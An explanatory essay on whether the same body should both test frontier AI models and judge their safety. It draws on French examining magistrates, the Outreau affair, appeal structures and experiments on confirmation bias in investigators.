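# Should the body that tests an AI model also decide whether it is safe? Investigation, judgment and appeal in AI auditing

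## What does an AI auditor do, and why compare it with a court?

In an AI audit, an outside body (the auditor) examines an AI model, or the company that builds it (the developer), and reports a conclusion. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, and the practice is now reaching AI. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of major developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

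An AI auditor may act as both investigator and adjudicator. The investigator gathers evidence about a model, for example by running tests, and the adjudicator judges that evidence against a standard. A verdict is a conclusion that has consequences, such as a certificate or a refusal. Critics of an auditor that fills both roles compare it with the examining magistrate, a judge who directs criminal investigations before trial in France and some other countries. The magistrate is said to investigate and judge with few checks.

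### The steps of an audit

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found the same three steps in each: developing the audit, collecting evidence, and judging the evidence. These steps apply to audits of a developer's governance, its security and the model itself. In a governance audit, most of the evidence is paperwork on how the company handles risk. A security audit covers the defences against theft of the model and its data, and a model audit covers what the model can do and how it behaves.

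Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help a novice break into a company's computer network. Developing the audit means choosing or building a benchmark, a fixed set of, say, 200 tasks with a scoring rule. The auditor has to make sure that success on those tasks is relevant to real attacks, which requires people who understand network security and people who understand models. If the audit has a pass mark, someone sets it at this stage. Developing the audit is closer to rule-making than to investigation or judgment, because whoever writes the test partly decides what "safe" will mean.

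To collect evidence, the auditor runs the model through the tasks and records the results. Stein and colleagues point out that this can take substantial engineering, since the auditor must format the data and get the testing software to work with the model. The auditor may have only "black-box" access, to the model's inputs and outputs, or "white-box" access, to its internal workings. It also has a good deal of discretion, since it decides how many attempts the model gets at each task and which tools the model may use. A model that fails on one attempt with no tools may succeed on the twentieth with good ones, so two honest auditors can collect quite different evidence about the same model.

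The adjudicator then judges the test results. If the model solved 31 of the 200 tasks, the adjudicator still has to decide whether that makes it dangerous. This means deciding whether those 31 tasks were the ones that matter, whether the developer's safeguards would stop a real user from getting the same help, and whether the result meets the standard. The verdict depends more on the adjudicator's own judgment when the standard is vague. A numerical limit on radio emissions leaves little to decide, but most AI standards are not yet that exact. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described the technical standards for AI systems as still in development, which leaves it unclear what auditors should hold those systems to.

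In the account by Stein and colleagues, the auditor who judges the data also decides whether more tests are necessary, so judging can lead back to testing. This complicates any plan to divide the work between an investigator and an adjudicator. If the adjudicator can order more tests, they do part of the investigator's job. Otherwise, they must judge using whatever data the investigator chose to collect.

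One body need not perform all three steps. Stein and colleagues found that in US aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies judge evidence that they and the operators' staff collected.

### What follows from the conclusion

Stein and colleagues leave out what happens after an audit. That part matters most for the comparison with a court, because there would be no reason to worry about a judge whose rulings had no effect. A favourable conclusion might allow a developer to release a model, and an unfavourable one might lead a regulator to refuse permission or the developer to hold the model back. The conclusion might also change the developer's position in a lawsuit.

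The drafting of SB 813, one of the two California laws, shows how far that last consequence can vary. The law provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that a state agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a scheme in which companies would volunteer for certification against a heightened standard of care and receive some protection from liability in return. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) summarised that spring's version as civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* include a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise. The legislature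 dropped that protection. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, no developer has to undergo an audit, and in a lawsuit over harm an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An audit conclusion that might have largely decided a case under the early drafts is therefore only one piece of evidence under the final law.

### Evaluations, audits and certificates

People often use these three words loosely, and the worry about combined roles applies to them in different degrees.

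An evaluation reports a measurement, such as "the model solved 31 of 200 tasks". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. The paper distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. An evaluator can get a measurement wrong, but readers are still free to decide what it means.

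Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Under their proposal, the audit report would set out the scope, the conclusion, the reasoning and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. It would also state one of four levels of assurance, because a clean report means less if the auditor mostly took the developer's word than if it checked the claims directly. Developers would get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. This is a useful safeguard, but it is not an appeal, because the auditor itself decides whether to accept the correction.

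A certificate is a statement that other people rely on, usually without seeing the evidence. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard on testing and certification. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met (reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*). Certification is attestation by a third party, as IAF's *What is certification* (2021) explains. Because attestation requires a decision, every certificate depends on an adjudicator of some kind, even if nobody uses the word. A note to the definition adds that the statement does not by itself give a legal guarantee. Any legal force a certificate has comes from the statutes and contracts that refer to it.

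An accreditation body assesses the organisations that test and certify, to confirm that they are competent and impartial. It does not assess the AI model.

In practice, even a cautious audit report can serve as a certificate if enough buyers treat it as one, whatever its author intended. Brundage and colleagues expect business customers, government agencies, investors and insurers to rely on audits, and they expect developers to use them as evidence in court. Few of these readers could check an audit's conclusion, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues also borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower task the auditor took on.

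### Inquisitorial and adversarial procedure

In an inquisitorial procedure, an official is responsible for finding both the facts that help the accused and those that hurt. The judge typically decides the order of the evidence, questions witnesses and weighs what they say. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) lists France, Italy, Latin America and much of Africa as places that follow this model. A system can be inquisitorial even if one official investigates and another gives the final decision. An AI auditor resembles the investigating official because it chooses the tests itself and is supposed to report both good and bad results. According to an LSU page on legal fact-finding, complex scientific evidence is the adversarial system's greatest weakness, because a judge and jury without the relevant knowledge cannot evaluate it, and this is why US federal agencies that handle technical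 matters use an inquisitorial method.

In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties present evidence to a decision-maker who did not gather it. Duke University names the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Pakistan among the countries that use it. The Law Association of New Zealand quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who said in *Jones v National Coal Board* (1957) that the judge sits to hear and determine the issues that the parties raise, "not to conduct an investigation". The procedure depends on both sides being able to prepare a case. According to LSU's page, US states seldom pay appointed defence lawyers enough to prepare one as thoroughly as a wealthy defendant's lawyers would. An adversarial audit would need somebody with the money, skill and access to test a model and argue against its developer, and a separate body to hear both sides.

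Real legal systems mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedure, as Duke University says. The labels also carry value judgments. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* ties praise of adversarial procedure to legal ideology, with "inquisitorial" process cast as its opposite. *Anti-Inquisitorialism*, an article on American criminal procedure, argues that lawyers disagree about what makes a system inquisitorial and have no standard account of why inquisitorial process is objectionable. If that is right, calling an AI auditor "inquisitorial" only describes it, and a critic still has to explain what goes wrong.

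### The argument against the combined auditor

The worry is easiest to examine when its parts are laid out one by one:

1. One body both gathers the evidence about an AI model and judges it.
2. That body's verdict carries real power.
3. Gathering the evidence distorts the judgment of it.
4. Few appeals can correct the result.

The critic concludes from these that a combined auditor will reach wrong and seriously harmful verdicts that nobody corrects, and that different people or organisations should therefore do the two jobs. A wrong verdict could be a false pass, which approves an unsafe model, or a false fail, which refuses a safe one.

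Each premise can be true or false independently of the others. An auditor may gather evidence and judge it but have almost no power, for example if it publishes an opinion that no buyer, court or regulator has to follow. Another may have great power over developers but work under an appeal body that examines the facts afresh. The argument does not apply to a laboratory that only runs tests and hands over the results, however influential those results become.

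The premise about distortion concerns how people think, while the others concern how institutions are set up. The others can be checked by reading statutes, contracts and organisation charts. The distortion premise is that someone who has spent weeks pursuing a suspicion becomes attached to it, reads ambiguous results in its favour, and stops testing once the expected answer appears. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens, and how strongly. This premise is also about individuals, whereas the first is about organisations. If an auditor has one team that tests and another that decides, the first premise still holds, even though the people deciding gathered none of the evidence.

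The proposed split therefore has two versions. Under internal separation, different people in the same organisation investigate and decide. Under structural separation, one organisation investigates and another decides.

In this argument, distortion makes wrong verdicts more frequent, their power makes each one more harmful, and the lack of appeals lets them stand. Fixing any one of these problems would reduce the worry, even if the same body still gathered the evidence and judged it. Splitting the two roles is therefore only one possible remedy, and it would leave the verdict's power and the shortage of appeals unchanged. A legislature could instead limit what a verdict does, as California's did when it made an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. It could also keep the combined auditor and create an appeal body with the expertise to rerun the tests. An auditor could publish its pass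 mark and testing plan before it begins, which would leave less room for a favoured theory to shape the result.

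## Does an examining magistrate both investigate and judge?

In France, the examining magistrate (*juge d'instruction*) investigates a criminal case and judges whether the evidence justifies a trial, but a different court decides whether the accused is guilty. Until 2001 the magistrate could also jail suspects during the investigation, and critics objected to that power most. An AI auditor that tests a model and then issues the final verdict on it would combine two roles that the French system assigns to separate bodies.

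Few French cases now reach an examining magistrate. *The French Prosecutor in Question* (Hodgson, 2010) puts the share at 20% in the 1960s, 8% in the 1990s and less than 4% by 2010. The cases that still reach one are often the most complex and sensitive, such as terrorism, fraud, drug trafficking and political corruption. The police investigate the rest under the direction of a public prosecutor.

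### A case from start to finish

An examining magistrate cannot open a case on their own initiative. According to *Judicial inquiry*, a French government guide on Service-Public.fr, a prosecutor can send the magistrate a written request that names the offences to investigate, and must do so for a *crime*, the gravest class of offence in French law. A victim can also apply, usually after a prosecutor has dropped their complaint or left it unanswered for three months. A magistrate who comes across other offences must report them to the prosecutor, who decides whether to widen the investigation (Article 80 of the criminal procedure code, in *Chapter I* of the title on investigating courts). An AI auditor that picks its own tests has more freedom than an examining magistrate.

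Once the case is open, the magistrate must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. They can question witnesses, bring accusers and suspects face to face, order searches and wiretaps, and commission expert reports. They can delegate some of this work to the police, but not the questioning of a person under formal investigation.

The magistrate can place somebody under formal investigation only if evidence makes it probable that the person took part in the offence, and must first give that person a chance to be heard. (The rule is in Article 80-1 of the code, and the University of Nottingham's *Examination of witnesses* has an English text.) Once under formal investigation, the suspect can read the file, have a lawyer present during questioning, and ask the magistrate to hear a witness or order the production of a document. Victims who have joined the case can make the same requests.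 The magistrate can refuse these requests.

Statements, expert reports and search records go into a written file, which goes to the trial court. This gives the magistrate influence over a decision they do not make. Hodgson argues that French judges find the file more credible than defence evidence because they see the file as the product of a neutral inquiry in the public interest and defence evidence as self-interested.

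The magistrate ends the investigation with one of two orders. A committal order sends the case to trial, in the assize court for a *crime* and in a lower court for lesser offences. A no-case order (*non-lieu*) ends the case because the facts are not an offence, nobody has identified the culprit or the evidence is too weak. The parties have ten days to appeal to the investigating chamber, a panel of the court of appeal. Article 49 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure bars magistrates from helping to judge any case they have investigated, and a judgment that breaks this rule is void.

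After a committal order, a court that did not run the investigation tests the evidence again. A no-case order means there is no trial, so the magistrate's own assessment is final unless somebody appeals or new evidence emerges. The magistrate therefore comes closest to both investigating and judging when making a no-case order. In an AI audit, the equivalent of a mistaken no-case order is passing an unsafe model, and the developer has no reason to appeal a pass.

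### Moving detention to another judge

Before 2001, the examining magistrate who was investigating a suspect, and who might be hoping for a confession, also decided whether to detain that suspect before trial. The law of 15 June 2000 gave this decision to a second judge in the same court, the *juge des libertés et de la détention*, or detention judge. From January 2001, an examining magistrate who wanted to detain a suspect had to ask the detention judge, who heard the prosecutor, the suspect and the suspect's lawyer before deciding. This form of internal separation meant that two judges had to agree to detain a suspect, while one could normally order their release.

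The reform disappointed its supporters. In the report of a parliamentary inquiry, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, Houillon (2006) found that detention judges granted 92.0% of requests in 2001 and 89.7% in 2004. The use and average length of detention both rose in the five years after the reform.

An approval rate of 90% does not by itself show that the detention judges approved requests without scrutiny. Jocelyne Rubantel, a former detention judge, told the inquiry that prosecutors and examining magistrates had already filtered out the weak cases, and Houillon accepted that the requests might have been justified. The evidence about working conditions is more damaging. Requests often arrived late at night, and Rubantel described making decisions at one in the morning about exhausted suspects who had not eaten. Most detention judges were generalists with other urgent work,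 which at Boulogne-sur-Mer included hearings on the detention of migrants that could take a whole morning. Detention judges could not attend the examining magistrate's interrogations. When a prisoner asked for release, the detention judge could not legally bring them to court and had to decide from the written file.

Detention judges also disagreed about what their job was. Some examined the strength of the evidence, while others thought that was not part of their job. Maurice Marlière, who made most of the detention decisions in the Outreau affair, told the inquiry that the law did not let him go back over the facts. Houillon pointed out that the code requires the detention judge to decide in light of the file.

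The reform therefore gave the decision to someone who had less time and knowledge than the investigator and relied on the investigator for most of what they knew. A regulator that receives a laboratory's report on an AI model would be in the same position if it could not rerun the tests or question the people who ran them.

### The Outreau affair

Outreau is a town next to Boulogne-sur-Mer, on the north coast of France. In December 2000, prosecutors there took up reports that a couple had sexually abused their children. The abuse was real, but some of the children and some of the adults involved later accused thirteen other people who turned out to be innocent.

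The examining magistrate sent seventeen people to trial. In July 2004, after two of the guilty defendants had withdrawn their accusations against others, the assize court at Saint-Omer acquitted seven people and convicted ten. Six of the ten appealed, and an assize court in Paris acquitted them all in December 2005. Twelve of the thirteen people acquitted had together spent nearly 26 years in prison awaiting trial, and another suspect had died in custody in 2002. The president and the prime minister apologised.

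France's National Assembly voted unanimously for an inquiry, which heard 221 people and declined to put the blame on one magistrate. According to the Assembly's *L'Assemblée au cœur des débats de société*, the inquiry found failures at every stage of the criminal justice process. The justice system had reacted late, despite many warnings from social services about the children. The police officers who interviewed the children had no training for it. The courts gave too much weight to psychologists' opinions on whether the accusers were credible, and the press reported an organised ring as established fact.

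Its criticism of the investigation is the most relevant to the worry about combined roles. According to Houillon, the magistrate worked alone and in a hurry, and followed a single theory. He questioned accusers together, which let them hear and build on one another's accounts. He asked leading questions, ignored contradictions and sometimes set aside evidence that favoured the accused. Hodgson adds that when a story about a murdered girl proved false, the magistrate removed the relevant testimony from the file, which hid from the defence and the trial court that some of the main witnesses had lied. Because the law treated the removal as an administrative step, the defence could not appeal against it.

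Some sixty judges and prosecutors handled the case at various stages and could have challenged the theory, but according to Hodgson, none of them did. The prosecutor shared the magistrate's view from the start, and the magistrate copied the prosecutor's conclusions into his final order. The courts treated suspects' denials as a reason to keep them in prison.

Outreau, often cited against the examining magistrate, is weaker evidence for splitting the roles than it first appears. By the time of the case, the law had already taken decisions on detention away from the magistrate, and he had no vote at the trial. Giving those decisions to other people did not help, because they worked from his file. The case does support the idea that an investigator can become attached to a theory, but one case cannot show how often this happens or whether the magistrate's judicial powers made it worse. Germany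 had no examining magistrate in the 1990s, yet accusations in the town of Worms led to three trials over the alleged rape of sixteen children. By 1997 the courts had acquitted 25 defendants, some of whom had spent nearly two years in custody.

### Panels, or no magistrate at all

Houillon concluded that the magistrate had been too isolated and proposed replacing the single magistrate with a panel. Deputies wrote the idea into a government bill that became law in March 2007. The text, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi tendant à renforcer l'équilibre de la procédure pénale*, provided for three examining magistrates on each investigation, with a senior one to coordinate them. In Houillon's plan, the magistrates could delegate routine work to one member of the panel but would decide together on detention and at the main turning points. A panel gives the investigator colleagues who know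 the evidence just as well and can object, but it does not separate investigation from judgment.

The panels never sat. Parliament postponed them to 2011, then several more times because the courts had too few judges, and repealed the scheme in 2016.

Meanwhile, in October 2008, President Nicolas Sarkozy's government set up a committee on criminal justice under Philippe Léger, a former advocate general at the European Court of Justice, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale. In January 2009, before the committee had reported, Sarkozy announced that he intended to abolish the examining magistrate, and two of its members resigned. The final report, delivered in September 2009, recommended abolishing the role and having a prosecutor lead every criminal investigation. The magistrate would become a "judge of inquiry and liberties", who would authorise wiretaps and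 other intrusive measures and rule on detention, but would not investigate.

Most of the committee thought that nobody responsible for an investigation can remain neutral about it. French lawyers like to say that an examining magistrate must be both Maigret, the fictional detective, and Solomon. A commission under the jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty had already reached the same view as the committee in 1990, though it also wanted to give the defence much stronger rights to take part in the investigation.

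Opponents of the Léger plan were mainly concerned about who would take over from the examining magistrate. Examining magistrates are politically independent, and the government cannot remove them from their posts. French prosecutors belong to a hierarchy headed by the minister of justice. Hodgson reports that in 2010 the minister could order a prosecutor in writing to bring a case, though not to drop one, and had a large say in promotions. In January 2009 prosecutors in Nancy received a reprimand for standing to applaud a speech on judicial independence by the president of their court. In 2013 parliament barred the minister from giving instructions in individual cases but left prosecutors under the minister's general authority. The European Court of Human Rights has also questioned whether French prosecutors are independent enough to count as a judicial authority.

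The case of Jacques Chirac, Sarkozy's predecessor as president, gave the opponents a good example during the debate. Chirac was accused of putting political staff on the city's payroll while he was mayor of Paris, at an estimated cost of €4.5 million. The prosecutor saw no evidence to support a trial. The examining magistrate, Xavière Simeoni, disagreed and sent the case to court with a 215-page order explaining why. Prosecutors asked for an acquittal at the trial, but the court convicted Chirac in December 2011. If the prosecutor had been in sole charge, as Léger proposed, the case would probably have ended in 2009.

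Defenders of the office also argue that examining magistrates do look for evidence on both sides. Houillon cites the 34,839 investigations that they closed in 2003, of which 8,294, or about 24%, ended in a no-case order. Without a breakdown by reason, this figure does not show how often a magistrate cleared someone they had seriously suspected. Magistrates also make no-case orders when nobody has identified a culprit, and some investigations open only because a victim insisted after a prosecutor had declined to act.

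A better argument is that prosecutors would have the same problem. They direct police investigations, and in 2010 they could also authorise the police to hold a suspect for up to 48 hours. Hodgson thinks the complaint about the magistrate's double role is rather weak now that another judge decides on detention, and that it applies more strongly to the prosecutor. Suspects would also have lost some protection. At that time, neither suspects nor their lawyers had any right to take part in a prosecutor's investigation before trial, and Léger would have extended the rights suspects had under an examining magistrate only to serious cases.

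France could have made its prosecutors independent first. Houillon objected that this would stop an elected government from setting a consistent criminal policy across the country. In Italy, where prosecutors are independent, critics complain that nobody can hold them to account. No available arrangement would have separated the roles and satisfied everyone about who controlled the investigator. The government eventually dropped the Léger plan and kept the examining magistrate.

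### Are there few appeals?

On paper, an examining magistrate's decisions are open to appeal, although critics who use the comparison also assume that appealing is hard. The accused can appeal against detention, the magistrate's main orders and the committal order. These appeals all go to the investigating chamber, which the procedure code, as reproduced in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2010-81 QPC du 17 décembre 2010* (2010), describes as the second tier of investigating court. The chamber can look at the facts and the law for itself, confirm or overturn a detention order, and annul investigative steps that broke the rules. In legal terms this is close to full review, in which the reviewer decides everything afresh.

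In practice the chamber deferred to the judges below it. Between May 2001 and April 2003 it upheld 60 of 67 detention decisions about seven of the Outreau suspects. The chamber's president told the inquiry that he had signed more than 20,000 rulings in eight years, at an average of 25 cases a hearing. Hearings were private, and lawyers could make only brief oral remarks. One member asked why she should go any further if she had read a colleague's reasons and agreed with them. Guy Canivet, then France's most senior judge, called the result a "judicial bureaucracy" in which each official relied on another and nobody was responsible for the decision.

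One episode suggests that closer attention would have made a difference. In August 2002 the chamber released one of the suspects on condition that she live with her brother. Four months earlier, with different members, it had refused her release without checking whether her brother could take her in.

In Germany, a higher court must review a case after six months of detention, whether or not the prisoner requests it, and the prosecutor must justify any delay. Houillon describes this review as meticulous. In 2003, about 80% of German detentions ended within six months and only 4.4% lasted more than a year, while the average in France for the most serious offences was 24 months. The German and French figures measure different things, and Houillon acknowledges that German investigations are generally shorter. Even so, the number of German detentions falls sharply after six months, as one would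 expect if the review had some effect.

For most offences, France has long allowed the accused to appeal after trial and have both the facts and the law heard again. The main exception was the assize court, which tries the gravest offences with a jury. Until 2001, a person convicted there could appeal only to the Court of Cassation, which corrects errors of law and does not reconsider the facts. The traditional justification was that a jury spoke for the people and had no superior. Every such case also had to go through the chamber above the examining magistrate before it could reach the jury. The law of June 2000 removed that compulsory stage and introduced an appeal in which a second assize court, with a larger jury, tries the whole case again. Since 2002, prosecutors have also been able to appeal against acquittals.

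Without this change, the six people whom the Paris court acquitted in 2005 could not have contested the facts. The investigating chamber reviewed the magistrate's file repeatedly and let the error stand. The trial courts, by contrast, heard the witnesses in person, and most of their jurors had never seen the file. Even then, the first trial corrected only half the mistake.

In *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986), the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška offers an explanation of why civil-law systems have so many appeals. He describes two ideal types of legal authority. In the hierarchical type, career officials work in ranks, and a junior official's decision is provisional until a superior has had the chance to check it. Review is routine and covers facts as well as law. It depends on written reasons and a complete file, because the superior did not hear the witnesses. In the coordinate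 type, authority belongs to people of roughly equal standing, many of them amateurs, such as jurors. They hear the evidence in a single concentrated trial, and their decision is normally final. They have no obvious superior to overrule them, and they often give no written reasons that a reviewer could examine.

No country matches either model exactly. French revolutionaries borrowed the assize jury from England in 1791. It introduced an element of coordinate authority into a hierarchical system, along with the coordinate system's tendency to restrict appeals.

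On this account, the complaint about few appeals applies more to common-law juries than to examining magistrates. An American jury gives no reasons for a guilty verdict. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), an appeal court reviewing the evidence must read it in the light most favourable to the prosecution and uphold the conviction if any rational jury could have reached it. This is deferential review, which overturns a decision only for serious error or unfair procedure. If the jury acquits, the prosecution cannot appeal. England had no general court of criminal appeal until 1907. Its Court of Appeal can now quash a conviction it considers unsafe, but the defendant normally needs permission to appeal, and the judges are reluctant to substitute their own view for that of jurors who saw the witnesses.

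Limiting appeals on the facts can be justified in common-law systems because the jury did not gather the evidence. The parties have also challenged each other's case in front of the jury, so a higher court has less need to examine the evidence again. An official inquiry has no such contest built in, so it relies on review from above instead. An AI auditor that ran its own tests, heard no opposing case and faced no appeal on the facts would lack the safeguards of both systems.

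Damaška's model also helps explain what went wrong at Outreau. A hierarchy needs a file so that superiors can check their juniors' work. But if a junior leaves something out, the superiors will not see it, however many of them review the file.

### Where other countries put the power

West Germany abolished its examining magistrates at the end of 1974, Portugal in 1987 and Italy in 1989. Switzerland followed in 2011, when a national code of criminal procedure replaced the cantons' own rules. Some cantons had already abolished the office. In each country, prosecutors took over investigations, and a judge who does not investigate received the power to approve searches, wiretaps and detention.

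These countries divided the magistrate's powers, but they also combined investigation and prosecution, which the French code of 1808 had tried to keep apart. Cambacérès, one of the code's architects, warned that a prosecutor who could also investigate would be "a little tyrant". How much the reforms limited power depends largely on whether the new judge actually checks the prosecutor.

Houillon found that the German judge has wider powers than the French detention judge but many of the same difficulties. They see a case only now and then, often in a hurry, and tend to check that the prosecutor's request is in order without examining its merits. Houillon thought that most of the real control came earlier, from prosecutors who did not want to risk a refusal. The workload leaves little time for closer review. German prosecutors dealt with almost 4.8 million cases in 2003, and the average investigation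 took 1.9 months.

Italy went furthest in trying to limit the influence of the investigator's file. Under the 1989 code, most of what the prosecutor collects stays out of the trial court's papers, and witnesses have to give their evidence again in court, where the defence can cross-examine them. In 1992 the Constitutional Court let much of the earlier material back in, and it took a constitutional amendment in 1999 to restore the principle. French and Italian officials told the inquiry that borrowing a procedure from another legal culture had been difficult, and that almost constant amendment had made the Italian code much less coherent.

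Switzerland is the clearest example of power moving to prosecutors. A Swiss prosecutor who considers the evidence sufficient can convict the accused without a trial by issuing a penal order, which can impose up to six months in prison. By most estimates, around nine in ten Swiss criminal convictions come from penal orders. Most of these orders concern traffic offences and other minor matters, and the cantons already used them before Switzerland abolished the examining magistrate in 2011. Germany has a similar procedure, but the prosecutor must ask a judge to issue the order.

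A Swiss prosecutor who issues a penal order is much closer to the combined AI auditor than a French examining magistrate is, because the same official investigates, judges the evidence and gives a verdict with legal force. As a safeguard, the accused can object without giving reasons, and if the prosecutor stands by the order, a court hears the case afresh. But the accused has only ten days to object, and most people do not, so the order becomes a final judgment without a judge having reviewed it.

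## Does gathering the evidence distort the judgment?

Someone who already suspects a particular answer tends to ask questions that favour it and to discount evidence against it. Experiments on judges, interrogators and students support this, although some of the measured effects are small. There is less support for the idea that gathering the evidence causes the bias, because people who only read a file show the same tendency. Economists argue separately against the combined investigator, even an unbiased one. If an investigator's reward depends on the final decision, looking for evidence on both sides can be a waste of effort.

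### Suspicion and the search for evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes two experiments on it by O'Brien and Ellsworth. In the first, people read a police file on a murder and stopped halfway to say who they thought had done it. Nearly all of them named the obvious suspect. The second half gave stronger evidence against a new suspect, but readers still tended to blame the first one. In the second experiment, O'Brien and Ellsworth asked people to think of reasons their suspect might be innocent, and the bias shrank.

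These readers had committed themselves to an answer before finishing the file, but had gathered none of the evidence. An adjudicator who comments on an AI model after seeing interim test results could be in the same position.

The participants in *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003) worked more like investigators, because they chose their own questions. Each of the 52 participants questioned a suspect who was either guilty or innocent of a mock theft. The researchers led some participants to expect that most suspects were guilty, and others that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They were also more likely to judge the suspect guilty. The extra pressure was greatest when the suspect was innocent.

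Pressure can make an innocent person nervous and defensive, which looks like guilt. The interrogators' expectations therefore affected the evidence as well as their opinion of it. Anyone who read a transcript would be reading answers to loaded questions, much as the later judges at Outreau worked from the magistrate's file. A separate adjudicator cannot correct this without the power to ask new questions.

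### Judges who have read the file

German trial judges normally study the investigation file before the hearing and then question the witnesses themselves. *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions* (Schunemann and Bandilla, 1989) discusses simulated trials in Germany and the United States that tested how this affects a judge's thinking. "Perseverance" means that information keeps its influence after it has turned out to be worthless. Some of the simulations tested how people weigh an incriminating statement after cross-examination has discredited it. Others tested how knowing the investigation file affects decisions at trial.

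Schunemann and Bandilla concluded that the ideal judge runs the trial actively but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither Germany nor the United States has such a judge, because the German judge is active but has read the file, and the American judge mostly leaves the questioning to the parties. For an AI audit, the equivalent would be an adjudicator who can question the testers and order new tests but took no part in the investigation and has not seen its provisional conclusions. The French detention judges were in almost the opposite position, since they depended on the file.

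Some of the older German experiments had samples that researchers would now consider too small. In a more recent one, 143 German judges and prosecutors read about a badly injured victim whose father was the suspect. A first witness supported the suspicion. A second witness either recognised the father's voice or said that the voice had sounded much too young to be his. The second witness had heard the voice under the same conditions in both versions, but the judges and prosecutors rated those conditions as poorer when the statement favoured the father.

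The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The lawyers considered the witness equally trustworthy in both versions and the statement about equally reliable. In a similar experiment, 519 students rated the witnessing conditions at 5.62 out of 9 if the statement fitted the suspicion and 4.87 if it did not. Law students were no less biased than other students. A difference of that size would rarely decide a case, but an audit involves many such ratings, and a suspicion could bias all of them in the same direction.

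The strongest evidence for having different people investigate and judge comes from decisions about bail. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes research in which judges who had refused a defendant bail themselves were almost three times more likely to convict than judges who had learned that another judge refused it. Part of that gap may exist because judges who refuse bail have probably already found the evidence convincing, whereas the comparison group may have included judges who would have granted it.

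Even so, the bail result suggests that making an early decision matters more than knowing about one, while the German work suggests that knowledge alone has some effect. If the bail result is the better guide, an auditor could get much of the benefit of separation internally by barring anyone who made an interim finding from voting on the verdict, much as the French rule keeps examining magistrates off the trial bench. If knowledge of the file causes most of the distortion, a new decision-maker helps only if somebody also controls what that person reads and when.

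### Neutral and partisan investigators

Critics of inquisitorial procedure often assume that partisans search harder for facts than neutral officials do. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, with 104 first-year law students acting as attorneys. The main question in the case was whether a man had acted in self-defence when he used a piece of glass to stab a friend who had knocked him to the floor in a tavern.

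The students had five chances to buy facts about the case. They paid in points, which they believed would affect their earnings, and each additional fact cost more than the last. Half of them represented a client and expected to earn more if that client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their earnings did not depend on the outcome. The experimenters set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

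Partisans searched harder only when most of the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts were favourable, they bought an average of 24.5 facts if their opponent was neutral and 27.5 if the opponent was also a partisan. Neutral students in the same position bought between 19.0 and 21.5. When the facts were balanced or favourable, there was no reliable difference. Pairs of students presented about 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement, so partisanship did not bring the judge more information overall.

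The mix of facts changed. Neutral students passed on almost exactly the mix they had found, while partisans left out nearly everything that hurt their client. The table shows the balance of evidence that reached the judge. The first number in each cell is the share favouring the side with a partisan investigator. If both sides or neither had one, it is the share favouring the side with less evidence.

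| Balance the students found | Two neutral investigators | One partisan, one neutral | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

When the evidence was even, the two partisans cancelled each other out. When it was uneven, the losing side searched harder, and the judge saw a closer contest than the facts justified. Lind and colleagues point out that this extra search helps to correct the first facts if they were unrepresentative, but makes a weak case look stronger than it is if they were accurate.

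The middle column may be the most important for AI audits. A developer that prepares its own evidence has an advocate, but the public has none if the auditor is neutral. In the experiment, having an advocate on only one side always shifted the evidence towards that side, and a 75–25 balance in its favour became 88–12. A neutral auditor may therefore report honestly and still leave the adjudicator with one-sided evidence.

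The neutral students reported what they found almost without bias, which is evidence against the premise that gathering evidence distorts judgment. But their task was easier than an auditor's. They had no verdict to give and no reputation at stake, and they could choose how many facts to buy but not which ones. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral students stopped buying facts once they felt confident about the case. An AI tester who stops after a run of reassuring results may miss a danger that a more determined opponent of the model would have found.

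### From mock trials to AI tests

Bias can affect technical evidence too, although computer tests leave less room for interpretation than witnesses do. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) discusses Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprint the FBI wrongly matched to one from the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An examiner has to decide which details of a blurred print matter, and what the examiner expects to find can influence that decision.

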